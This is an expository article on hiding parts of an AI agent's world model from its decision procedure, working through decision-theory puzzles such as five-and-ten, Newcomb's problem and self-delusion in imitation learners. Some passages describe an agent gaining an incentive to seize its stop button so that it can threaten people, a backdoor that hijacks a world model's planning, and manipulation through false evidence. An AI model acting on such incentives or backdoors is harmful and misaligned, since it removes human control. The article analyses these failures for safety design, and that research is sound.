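# Limiting what an AI's decision procedure can see of its world model

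## The parts of an agent and what can be hidden between them

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Designers often divide this work between a world model, which predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each action the agent could take, and a decision procedure, which chooses an action based on whatever information it receives. The interface between them is the set of messages that may pass to the decision procedure from the world model or from anything else that observes the world. A wide interface gives the decision procedure access to everything the agent knows, while a narrow one passes along only a summary, a number for each action, or a single suggestion.

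Designers narrow the interface to try to prevent certain failures. A planner with no information about its own off switch may have less reason to guard it, and a planner that never receives a stranger's e-mail cannot follow instructions in it. Whether narrowing the interface prevents these failures depends on what other information reaches the planner.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, separates the two parts in the same way. The world model describes how things change under different actions, and the planner queries it to choose among those actions to meet an objective. According to the survey, blurring the two roles makes it hard to tell whether a failure began with wrong predictions, a wrong objective or a poor search. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) describes a way to find out, which is to run the same planner once on the learned model and once on the true world, then compare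 how well the two resulting behaviours do in reality. A large gap between them suggests that the learned model is at fault.

Existing agents use several interfaces. *TrojanWorld* (2026), a study of attacks on agents with world models, describes planners that use the model to compute a single score for each candidate plan, then carry out the first step of a high-scoring plan. Other agents consult the model only when they choose to. In an example from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), an agent locked in a room can simulate both breaking a metal door and crawling through an air vent before trying either. Some agents have no explicit world model, and many trained networks have no clear boundary between predicting and choosing.

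### One choice under four interfaces

Predictions alone do not rank actions; the agent also needs a measure of how good each outcome would be. The standard formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its worth and adds up the products:

Q(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

Here P(outcome given a) is the probability that the world model assigns to an outcome if the agent takes action a, and U(outcome) is how much that outcome is worth. The total, Q(a), is the action value, a single number that estimates how good the action's results would be.

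Suppose a purchasing program must order from one of three suppliers. Supplier A has a 90% chance of delivering a result worth 10 and otherwise delivers nothing of value. Supplier B delivers a result worth 14 half the time and 2 the other half. Supplier C always delivers a result worth 7. The action values are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for A, 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2 = 8 for B, and 7 for C, so A is the best choice under the formula.

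| Interface | What the decision procedure receives | What it can no longer work out |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Every outcome for each supplier, with its probability and worth | Nothing that the model could answer |
| Summary | Average and worst result: A 9 and 0, B 8 and 2, C 7 and 7 | How likely A's worst result is |
| Action values | A 9, B 8, C 7 | Whether A carries any risk at all |
| Bare recommendation | "Order from A" | How close the choice was, or which supplier comes second |

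The missing information matters once the goal changes. If the buyer's factory needs a result worth at least 5 to keep running, the full model shows that the chance of success is 90% with A, 50% with B and 100% with C. The summary still identifies C as safe, but it cannot show that A is much more likely to succeed than B. The action values rank C last, even though it is the only safe supplier. And if A runs out of stock, a bare recommendation gives the decision procedure no basis for choosing between B and C.

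A summary also depends on what its designer thinks matters. If the summary uses the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, instead of the worst result, the suppliers score 3, 6 and 0. A then looks steadier than B, even though A's worst result is lower. By choosing the measure, the designer decides what "risky" means before the decision procedure starts.

Action values are still an adequate interface for a fixed goal. If U captures everything the buyer cares about, the action with the largest value is the best one, and the decision procedure needs no other information. U can even include the buyer's dread of failed deliveries. If A's failure is scored at −20 instead of 0, A's value drops to 7 and B wins with 8. The decision procedure then avoids A but has no access to the reason.

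Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls a compressed representation "control sufficient" if an agent using it can perform as well as one using its entire history. In the classic case from control engineering, a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, a controller loses nothing by treating its best estimate of the system's state as the truth. In other systems, it may need the full probability distribution over possible states. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates sufficiency for a task from sufficiency for safety. The factory that needs at least 5 shows why, because the three action values were enough to maximise the average but useless for avoiding a shutdown.

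### Three ways for a choice to go wrong

In delusional reasoning, an agent bases its choice on a false belief that its own way of reasoning or learning produced. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that always takes the left path because it expects to take the right one only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It expects such damage to cause many other problems too. Since the agent never takes the right path, it never gets the experience that would correct the belief.

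Exploitative reasoning means choosing an option because the agent has overestimated it. If all three suppliers were really worth 8, and the estimates of 9, 8 and 7 differed only through error, the buyer would order from A, expect 9 and get 8 on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that it can occur even when a model is highly accurate on its training data, because the search for the best option systematically favours overestimated ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the model passes the usual checks for accuracy and calibration, yet the chosen option is predicted to achieve at least three quarters of the best attainable result and achieves zero. Hiding the model's details does not prevent the problem by itself, since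 comparing a few numbers is enough to cause it.

Manipulation means that an outside party steers the agent's choice through what the agent reads or models. Supplier B could post false complaints about A until the world model's estimate of A's reliability fell below 80%, which would give B the highest action value. This would work even though the decision procedure never saw the complaints. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. *Agentic World Modeling* describes a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted in advance, that reorders a few decisive imagined futures to take over the agent's planning.

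### What "given this action" means

The formula for action values does not specify how to read the word "given". *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the two standard readings. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence, so considering an action may change the agent's beliefs about hidden facts. Causal decision theory treats the action as an outside intervention, so considering it can change the agent's beliefs only about what the action causes.

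Logical decision theory is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs or someone predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents one member of the family and illustrates it with two psychological twins who must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other twin nothing. A causal reasoner takes the twin's choice as fixed, finds that defecting always adds $1,000, and defects. The twin does the same, so each receives $1,000. A functional reasoner asks what would follow from each conclusion their shared reasoning could reach, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and cooperates. The two theories agree in simple settings, where events correlate with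 the agent's action only if the action causes them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the logical approach still needs a formal theory of logical causality, without which nobody can say how to discover from observation and experiment what a different output of the algorithm would bring about.

When a decision procedure receives only action values, the way those values were computed has already settled this dispute. A procedure that receives a value of $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting will cooperate, even if its designers were causal decision theorists.

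### Hiding, leaving out and forbidding

Hiding a fact from the decision procedure is different from keeping it out of the world model or limiting the agent's actions. Suppose supplier A's factory is on a flood plain and floods account for its entire 10% failure rate. If designers hide the flood plain only from the decision procedure, the world model still takes it into account and outputs 9 for A. If they keep floods out of the world model, it outputs 10, and the buyer has a false picture of A. (Barring a whole subject from an agent's model is called epistemic exclusion.) If they forbid orders from A, the buyer's knowledge and action values stay the same, and it orders from B even though it can see that A's number is higher.

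In the first case, the flood plain is hidden from the decision procedure but still affects its input. If the factory had been on a hill, the procedure would have received 10 instead of 9. Hiding is therefore weaker than noninterference, which requires that changing the protected input cannot change what a given part of the system does or receives.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) combines hiding with a limit on actions in a design for an agent with a stop button. The agent learns a model of its environment from a record of observations. It then plans in an altered version of that model, in which pressing the button does not stop it, so the planner has no direct incentive to prevent a press. A separate interlock normally passes on the agent's planned actions. It replaces every further action with doing nothing once someone presses the real button, a time limit runs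 out, or the expected score of the agent's plan rises above a set maximum.

Holtman also describes how an indirect incentive can arise. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider threatening people until they help. If the altered model predicts people accurately, it will show that threats work better when the agent first blocks access to the button, because people know the button can stop the agent. The planner then has a reason to seize the button, although its model still contains nothing about the button stopping it.

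### An agent inside the world it models

Facts about the agent are especially hard to hide when the agent is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in the game. His screen and controller are natural places to put an interface. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her, so her choice is an event that her world model may predict. Most formal theories describe agents like Alexei. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the same comparison for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that interacts with its environment from outside.

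Removing an agent from its own world model is harder than deleting one entry. Holtman notes that each record of a past situation and the action the agent took is also a sample of its behaviour, so a second learning system could reconstruct the decision procedure from these records. Holtman's agents never use such a self-model for planning, but their data still contains what is needed to build one. Other agents can also reveal to an agent what it will do. *Embedded Agency* considers a predictor that tells an agent its next action. If several different predictions would each come true once the agent heard them, the predictor can choose the agent's action by choosing which one to share.

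Some decision theories also require knowledge that a designer might want to remove. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes how functional decision theory places the agent's decision process inside its causal model, so that the agent can reason about everything that depends on it. If the decision process is removed from the model, the twin's choice no longer appears to depend on the agent's reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. For such an agent, its choice is evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it.

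The evidence an action gives about a hidden fact can affect the values passed to the decision procedure. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten. Suppose petting has a value of 1, having the parasite has a value of −10, and the chance of having it is 60% among those who pet and 20% among those who refrain. Evidential reasoning gives action values of −5 for petting and −2 for refraining, so the agent refrains. If half of all agents pet, the overall chance of infection is 40%, and causal reasoning gives −3 and −4, so the agent pets. A decision procedure that receives only the two action values has no information about parasites, but under evidential reasoning the link between the parasite and the agent's behaviour still determines its choice.

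A world model that includes the agent may also be unable to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan et al., 2026) distinguishes models that take actions as inputs from joint models, which take no inputs and predict what agent and environment will do together. In its example, one action resets a hidden bit at random and another holds it in place, and the agent never holds more than twice in a row. A joint model needs only finitely many states to predict this agent and environment, whereas a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many. However, the joint model contains no prediction for a third consecutive hold.

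Learning can fail even when the model assigns a probability to the action. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that models its actions and observations as one stream. They prove that in an environment that only echoes each action back, there are sequences of actions for which the agent never reliably learns to predict the echo. An adversary picks the actions in the proof, so the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments.

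Under the evidential reading, P(outcome given a) is undefined when the model gives action a probability zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to leave some uncertainty about every action. This keeps the formula defined but doesn't make its answers sensible. The agent that always goes left also gave going right a small probability, but attributed all of it to cosmic rays, so its estimate of what would happen if it went right assumed that cosmic rays had caused the action.

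## An agent that can prove what it will do

The agent that always went left was still at least slightly unsure of its next move. An agent that reasons by formal proof may have no doubt at all, because a program with access to its own source code may be able to prove which action it will take. *Embedded Agency* uses a very easy choice to show how knowing its own action this way can lead an agent to take the worse option.

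### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent and its surroundings are both computer programs, and each has access to the other's code. The surroundings simply pay out whatever the agent takes. Before choosing, the agent searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

If I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10. If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it seems there should be no proof that the $5 is the better choice.

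The explanation rests on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about proof systems that can reason about their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. The system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □P for "P has a proof", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. A consistent system therefore can't prove □P → P for every statement P, only for those it can prove anyway.

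The argument also depends on what "if" means in formal logic. "If X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so whenever X is false, the statement is true regardless of Y.

Now let P be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing."

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search reaches it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The surroundings pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
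3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its condition is false.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system has the code of both programs and can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid. In formal logic, "if I take $10, I get nothing" is true of this agent because it never takes the $10. The agent's mistake is to treat the statement as a forecast of what would happen if it did. Such a forecast is a spurious counterfactual, a false "if I did X, then Y" that an agent can prove only because it will not do X. Further thought does not correct the error, because the agent's reliance on the proof makes the conclusion true.

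One could object that the design is lopsided, because a proof can only push the agent towards the $5. *Embedded Agency* therefore considers an agent that searches through proofs from the shortest up and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for each bill. In the simple game, this agent takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly grow when the surroundings become more complicated. If a designer replaces the surroundings with a program that pays the same amounts but is harder to analyse, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

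Showing the decision procedure only action values would not help. If a separate world model ran the proof search, it would output a value of 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, and the decision procedure would still take the $5. To prevent the failure, a designer has to keep knowledge of the choice out of the reasoning that produces those values.

A spurious counterfactual harms the agent only when it makes the better option look worse. A person about to take the $10 might hold the odd belief that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still leaves with the larger bill.

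### Making the choice unprovable

Under the "playing chicken" rule, an agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. In the online discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Vladimir Nesov explains why an agent can follow such a rule without contradiction. A programmer can write an algorithm that responds to the prediction "you will take the $5" by taking the $10. This is consistent with logic because it only ensures that the algorithm will never find a correct proof of that prediction.

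Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem proved "if I take $10, I get nothing". From the code of its surroundings, it can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Both statements can be true only if it does not take the $10, so it could prove that it won't. The rule would then make it take the $10, and it would have proved something false. If the proof system proves only truths, this cannot happen, so the spurious proof does not exist. Garrabrant concludes that an agent with this rule will, given enough time, prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10.

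The rule leaves the world model intact. The agent still has its complete source code, and anyone who runs the program to the end will learn that it takes the $10. That run amounts to a proof of the choice, but the proof is longer than any the agent examines before choosing.

Chris Leong's variant of the problem uses a correlated fact to get around the rule. His agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Suppose it will choose 5. A detailed enough scan of its brain might let it prove that it will picture 5, without first proving anything about its choice. It can also prove from the scan that if it chooses 10, it pictures 10. Assuming it chooses 10, it therefore pictures both numbers, which contradicts the fact that it pictures only one. Anything follows from a contradiction, including "if I choose 10, I get nothing". The rule hasn't applied, because the agent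 has proved something only about a mental image.

Whether this defeats the rule depends on how thorough the agent's search is. "I will not choose 10" follows in one short step from "I will picture 5" and "if I choose 10, I will picture 10 instead". An agent that takes this step will follow the rule and choose 10. Garrabrant notes that the rule comes from work on systems that draw every consequence of what they have proved. A prover that produces theorems at random might miss "I take the $5" but find "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the longer statement would work just as well in the argument from Löb's theorem. Designers can reduce the risk by making the agent search further for proofs about its own choice than for proofs about consequences. They would still need to be sure that the extra searching finds every fact that reveals the choice.

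Leong's broader complaint is that the rule prevents one kind of contradiction but does not define what "if I chose 10" should mean.

A copy of the agent can play the same role as the mental image. In an example from Garrabrant, an agent and its twin run the same code, each faces the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards any proof about its own action, but it can still learn its choice by reasoning about its twin. It can prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the $5, and therefore that taking the $10 would produce a mismatch and pay nothing. It can also prove that the two always choose alike, so that taking the $10 would pay $10. Because these answers are incompatible, the agent falls back on its default of $5. The twin does the same, which confirms the proof about the twin.

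### Exploring at random

Doubt about the situation does not solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%. Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take every action with some small probability. Over many similar choices, the agent sees what the $10 bill yields and can correct a false belief about it.

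This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it can treat exploratory rounds as a special case, and what it learns from them will not carry over to its ordinary choices. The agent can keep exploration unpredictable by switching to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is much like playing chicken, except that the agent switches because it is confident of its action rather than because it has proved what it will do.

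Exploration is risky when some actions are irreversible. As Garrabrant says, an agent that keeps exploring will sooner or later try something like shutting itself off. Exploration can also mislead the agent. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may fail to predict the theft or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. The experiment then makes stealing look profitable, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

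Garrabrant gives another example of small experiments misleading an agent. The agent plays a coin-matching game against a predictor that knows the probability with which the agent will choose heads, but not the actual choice. The agent wins if the two choices match. The predictor chooses heads if the agent's probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that chooses heads 10% of the time wins 10% of its games, and one that chooses heads 20% of the time wins 20%. If the agent extrapolates from these results, it will expect to win every game by always choosing heads, but it would lose every game because the predictor would choose tails. Its best strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, which wins half the time.

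### Treating the action as an intervention

Garrabrant also observes that an agent with a private source of randomness, and a guarantee that the random bits affect nothing else, has all it needs to act on causal decision theory. It can work out what would follow if the bits picked its action, regardless of its usual reasons for acting. It could work out the same thing without randomness by treating the action as an intervention.

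In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can intervene by replacing its own program, in its description of the surroundings, with one that always takes the $10. The calculated payoff is then $10, compared with $5 for a program that always takes the $5. Löb's theorem does not cause a problem here, because the replacement programs do not search for proofs and their behaviour does not depend on what anyone can prove. The agent may even know that it will take the $10, since neither calculation uses that fact.

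But the agent must know what to replace. The twins in the earlier example get nothing if they choose differently. If the agent replaces only its own program and believes that its twin will take the $5, it calculates $5 for a match and nothing for a mismatch, so it takes the $5. Its twin reasons the same way, and both miss the $10 they could have had. If the agent replaces both programs together, it takes the $10. The idea of an intervention does not settle which of these is right. *Embedded Agency* traces the difficulty to the way people pose such problems. A person who asks how different agents would do in a situation has already divided it into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, but an agent inside the world has to find that division for itself.

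### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

A trained network can fail in a similar way without proving anything. Sequence models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn to predict the next item in a record. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work, then carrying out the actions it predicts the expert would take. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why the resulting agent may mistake its own actions for evidence about the world.

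The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the box the expert opens always holds the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 half the time. If it picks box 1, it treats the choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain that it will find the prize there.

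To predict the result, the model multiplies the chance of a prize in each arrangement of the boxes by the probability of that arrangement. The first term below is for a prize in box 1 and the second for a prize in box 2:

P(prize given box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize given do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The first line treats the choice as evidence, so the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. The second treats the choice as an intervention, written "do", and leaves the two arrangements equally likely. The model still records which box it picked, but it no longer infers the prize's location from that pick.

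Over a series of choices, the delusion can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, to a third. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best, so an imitator that counts its own play as evidence also multiplies the odds by six, and they double despite the loss. In one run of 20 rounds, such an imitator played machine 3 nineteen times and never tried the best machine. In two of the three runs, it settled mostly on a wrong machine. When the imitator treated its past plays as interventions, it was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of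 all three runs.

The correction requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box put the prize there, the model's certainty would be justified, yet the records of the expert's choices would look the same. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training in which the model makes its own choice and the expert then reveals the right one. They leave open the problem of training from old records alone. They also expect the delusion to have little effect where the model's observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

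Imitation from old records remained an active research problem in 2026. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that the results of an imitator's actions can differ substantially from the expert's records if the expert saw things that the imitator cannot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives an example from driving. A driver brakes for a hazard, and braking turns on a dashboard light. An imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is already on, so once it started braking, it would keep braking.

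*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in a language model. A model asked who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell". Its next prediction is then based on text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such text have usually checked. So the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

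Douglas and colleagues also tested a remedy, which is to train the model further on the results of its own actions. In the experiment, a small network had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The network learned from experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock on the first try, so it expected the lock to open as soon as it had set the last switches. They measured the gap between its expectation and the truth at 1.39, on a scale where 0 means no delusion. Further training on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, reduced the gap to 0.18. The network had learned that it did not know the code, but its success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

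The same work identifies a delusion about the agent's future choices that is closer to the five-and-ten problem. A player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If players choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model trained on these games and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It undervalues starting with a diamond because it predicts that it would choose badly afterwards, even though it would actually choose diamonds for the rest of the game.

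Repeated training on the model's own winning games corrects this. The chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches certainty. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process leads to optimal play in games of this general kind if the model starts with some chance of taking every action. They also suggest that designers might sometimes want to preserve such delusions, so that a powerful model stays mistaken about what it can control. That would limit the agent through false beliefs, which further training on its own actions would tend to correct.

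More recent language models have shown a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list assigning a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. They then altered the record of the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and larger models were no less affected. The list gave the models all the information they needed, so the errors could not have misled them about a hidden fact. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect.

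### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Philosophers have debated a human version of this problem since the 1970s. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that someone deciding between two options should not also assign a probability to choosing each one.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues from betting. Suppose a woman can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and prefers the $10. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the $10. She can guarantee a win by buying the ticket and taking the $10, so any price below $1 is worth paying. If the price she would pay measures how strongly she believes that she will take the $10, she is certain of it. But for Levi, an option that she is certain she will not take is no longer an option. That leaves her with only one, and a theory of rational choice cannot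 help her. Levi concludes that probabilities for one's own options either have this result or play no part in weighing the options, in which case they are useless. He does not claim that such probabilities are incoherent.

For an AI agent, this suggests a world model that gives the probability of each outcome for each action but no probability for the action itself. Much of machine learning already works this way. Ortega and colleagues note that in control engineering and reinforcement learning, the action selects which probabilities apply and is not an uncertain event. Such a model never has to divide by the probability of an action. But leaving out that probability is not enough if the model contains the agent's source code, because the agent can still deduce its choice. Levi also has a weaker requirement, that a deliberating agent regard every option as a serious possibility. The playing-chicken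 rule comes close to enforcing this, since it keeps the agent from proving that it won't take a given option.

Wlodek Rabinowicz disputes the argument from betting in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The woman's willingness to buy the ticket and take the $10 together does not show what she would pay for the ticket alone. If a bet changes the chance of the event it is about, it is a poor measure of belief, but the belief may still exist. Levi replies that when she considers the ticket on its own, she is not choosing between the bills, and he has no objection to her predicting then what she will do.

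The decision theorist Jim Joyce accepts that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts, as long as they aren't used to calculate any act's expected value. His reason, as Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, is that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. For a designer, this is a noninterference requirement. The world model may predict the agent's choice, but changing the prediction must not change the action values. The five-and-ten agent violates this requirement because the low value it gives the $10 bill depends on the fact that it will take the $5.

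Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, because its beliefs about its own decision are self-fulfilling. Garrabrant's twin example shows that an agent would have to ignore more than the evidence about itself. The agent disregarded every proof about its own action and still took the $5, because a proof about its twin carried the same information.

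Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects Levi's position and argues that probabilities for one's own options have many possible uses. One of his objections bears on hiding. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has a probability for her worrying, he also has one for going to Iraq. So to have no probability for going to Iraq, he must have none for her worrying, or for anything else that he knows depends on his choice in this way. Hájek takes this as a reason to reject Levi's position, but a designer who accepts that position can use the example to see how much the world model would have to leave blank.

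In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think such blanks are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows nothing reliable while its panels are turning, and a detective who is still working through new evidence has no settled opinion about whether the butler is guilty or about anything that depends on it. They think much of the dispute is about what to call a belief. In their paper on Joyce, they imagine a person who carries a digital assistant that estimates the probability of each of his possible actions. The person alone has no such probabilities, but the person and assistant together do. For an AI agent, the choice between these descriptions matters less than whether its decision procedure can see such estimates while it is deciding.

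Others ask what an agent would lose by not seeing predictions about itself. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, considers someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking of training for a marathon. If a lottery with a 30% chance of success decided who could run, she would have to accept the odds. Whether she keeps training is up to her, so it would be a mistake to treat the 30% the same way. But her record is still evidence that training will be hard, and a reason to arrange some support. An interface built on this idea would pass on the agent's record as information about difficulty and leave out the forecast that the agent will fail.

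Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can be completely certain of what she will do and still have to decide to do it. She may trust a friend's prediction that she will adopt a child, for example, and still have to work out her reasons for adopting. Hieronymi thinks the problem arises when people predict that they will do something other than what they think best. Her example is a professor who has good reason to write a review but knows that he will put it off, and so would do better to decline the invitation. Without predictions about his own conduct, he would accept it. Levi's restriction would still let him use this prediction, because it covers only the choice a person is making now. An agent with the same restriction could not predict its current decision, but it could still plan around the mistakes it expects to make later.

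## Agents kept from reasoning about other minds

An agent that doesn't predict its own choice may still be able to work out what someone else has predicted it will choose. This gives it nearly the same information, as the proof about the twin did in Garrabrant's example. The standard setting for this difficulty is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses after someone has predicted its choice.

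### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the player's choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who treats the choice as evidence about the forecast does these sums:

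Take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, the player should take one box as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

A causal reasoner treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. If q is the probability that it holds the million, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. Yet 99% of the players who follow that advice find the opaque box empty. An agent using functional decision theory takes one box because the forecast depends on the reasoning that also produces its choice, which is the same reason it cooperates with a twin.

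### When the agent can simulate the predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute. The agent, which follows a form of logical decision theory, can simulate the predictor in full.

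1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, and it keeps that probability whatever else the agent supposes, including that it takes only one box.
3. With the contents settled, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent will simulate it, and it can follow steps 1 to 3 without running the agent. It forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
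5. The agent's simulation therefore correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

An agent that chooses without using the forecast can treat the forecast as depending on its own reasoning, and take one box. If the predictor can work out that the agent will do this, it fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. Ignorance of the forecast would not be enough by itself, since a causal reasoner takes both boxes even without simulating anything.

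As with the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, hiding the forecast from the decision procedure doesn't help if the world model still uses it to calculate action values, which would then be $0 for one box and $1,000 for both. The agent gets the million only if the values come from a calculation that doesn't take the forecast as given, which gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

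The strength of an agent's axioms matters as well as its computing power. In a formal version of the problem, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, and one of them has axioms strong enough to prove that the other's proof system proves only truths. The agent tries the possible payoffs from the largest down and takes the first action that it can prove leads to one of them. If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can trust the predictor's proofs, so it proves that the box is full if and only if it takes just that box, and it gets $1 million. If the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can still find out what the predictor's program outputs by tracing it step by step, but it can't prove that the output is a correct forecast, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. One could defend this choice, because the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

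Repeated play can give the agent a reason to stay predictable. Suppose the predictor can simulate the agent as long as the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor can follow. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the box is full when it avoids such programs and takes one box. In a single encounter, it has no such experience to learn from, and in the last round of a series, it gains nothing later from having been predictable.

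### Why free information can do harm

It seems strange that an agent could lose money by knowing more. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, the average worth of an agent's results weighted by probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If e stands for a possible observation and Q(a given e) for the value of action a after observing e, the theorem is:

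Σ P(e) × max Q(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × Q(a given e)

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best action for each observation. The right side is the value of choosing one action in advance. An agent that looks can still take the action it would have chosen without looking, so looking can't leave it worse off on average.

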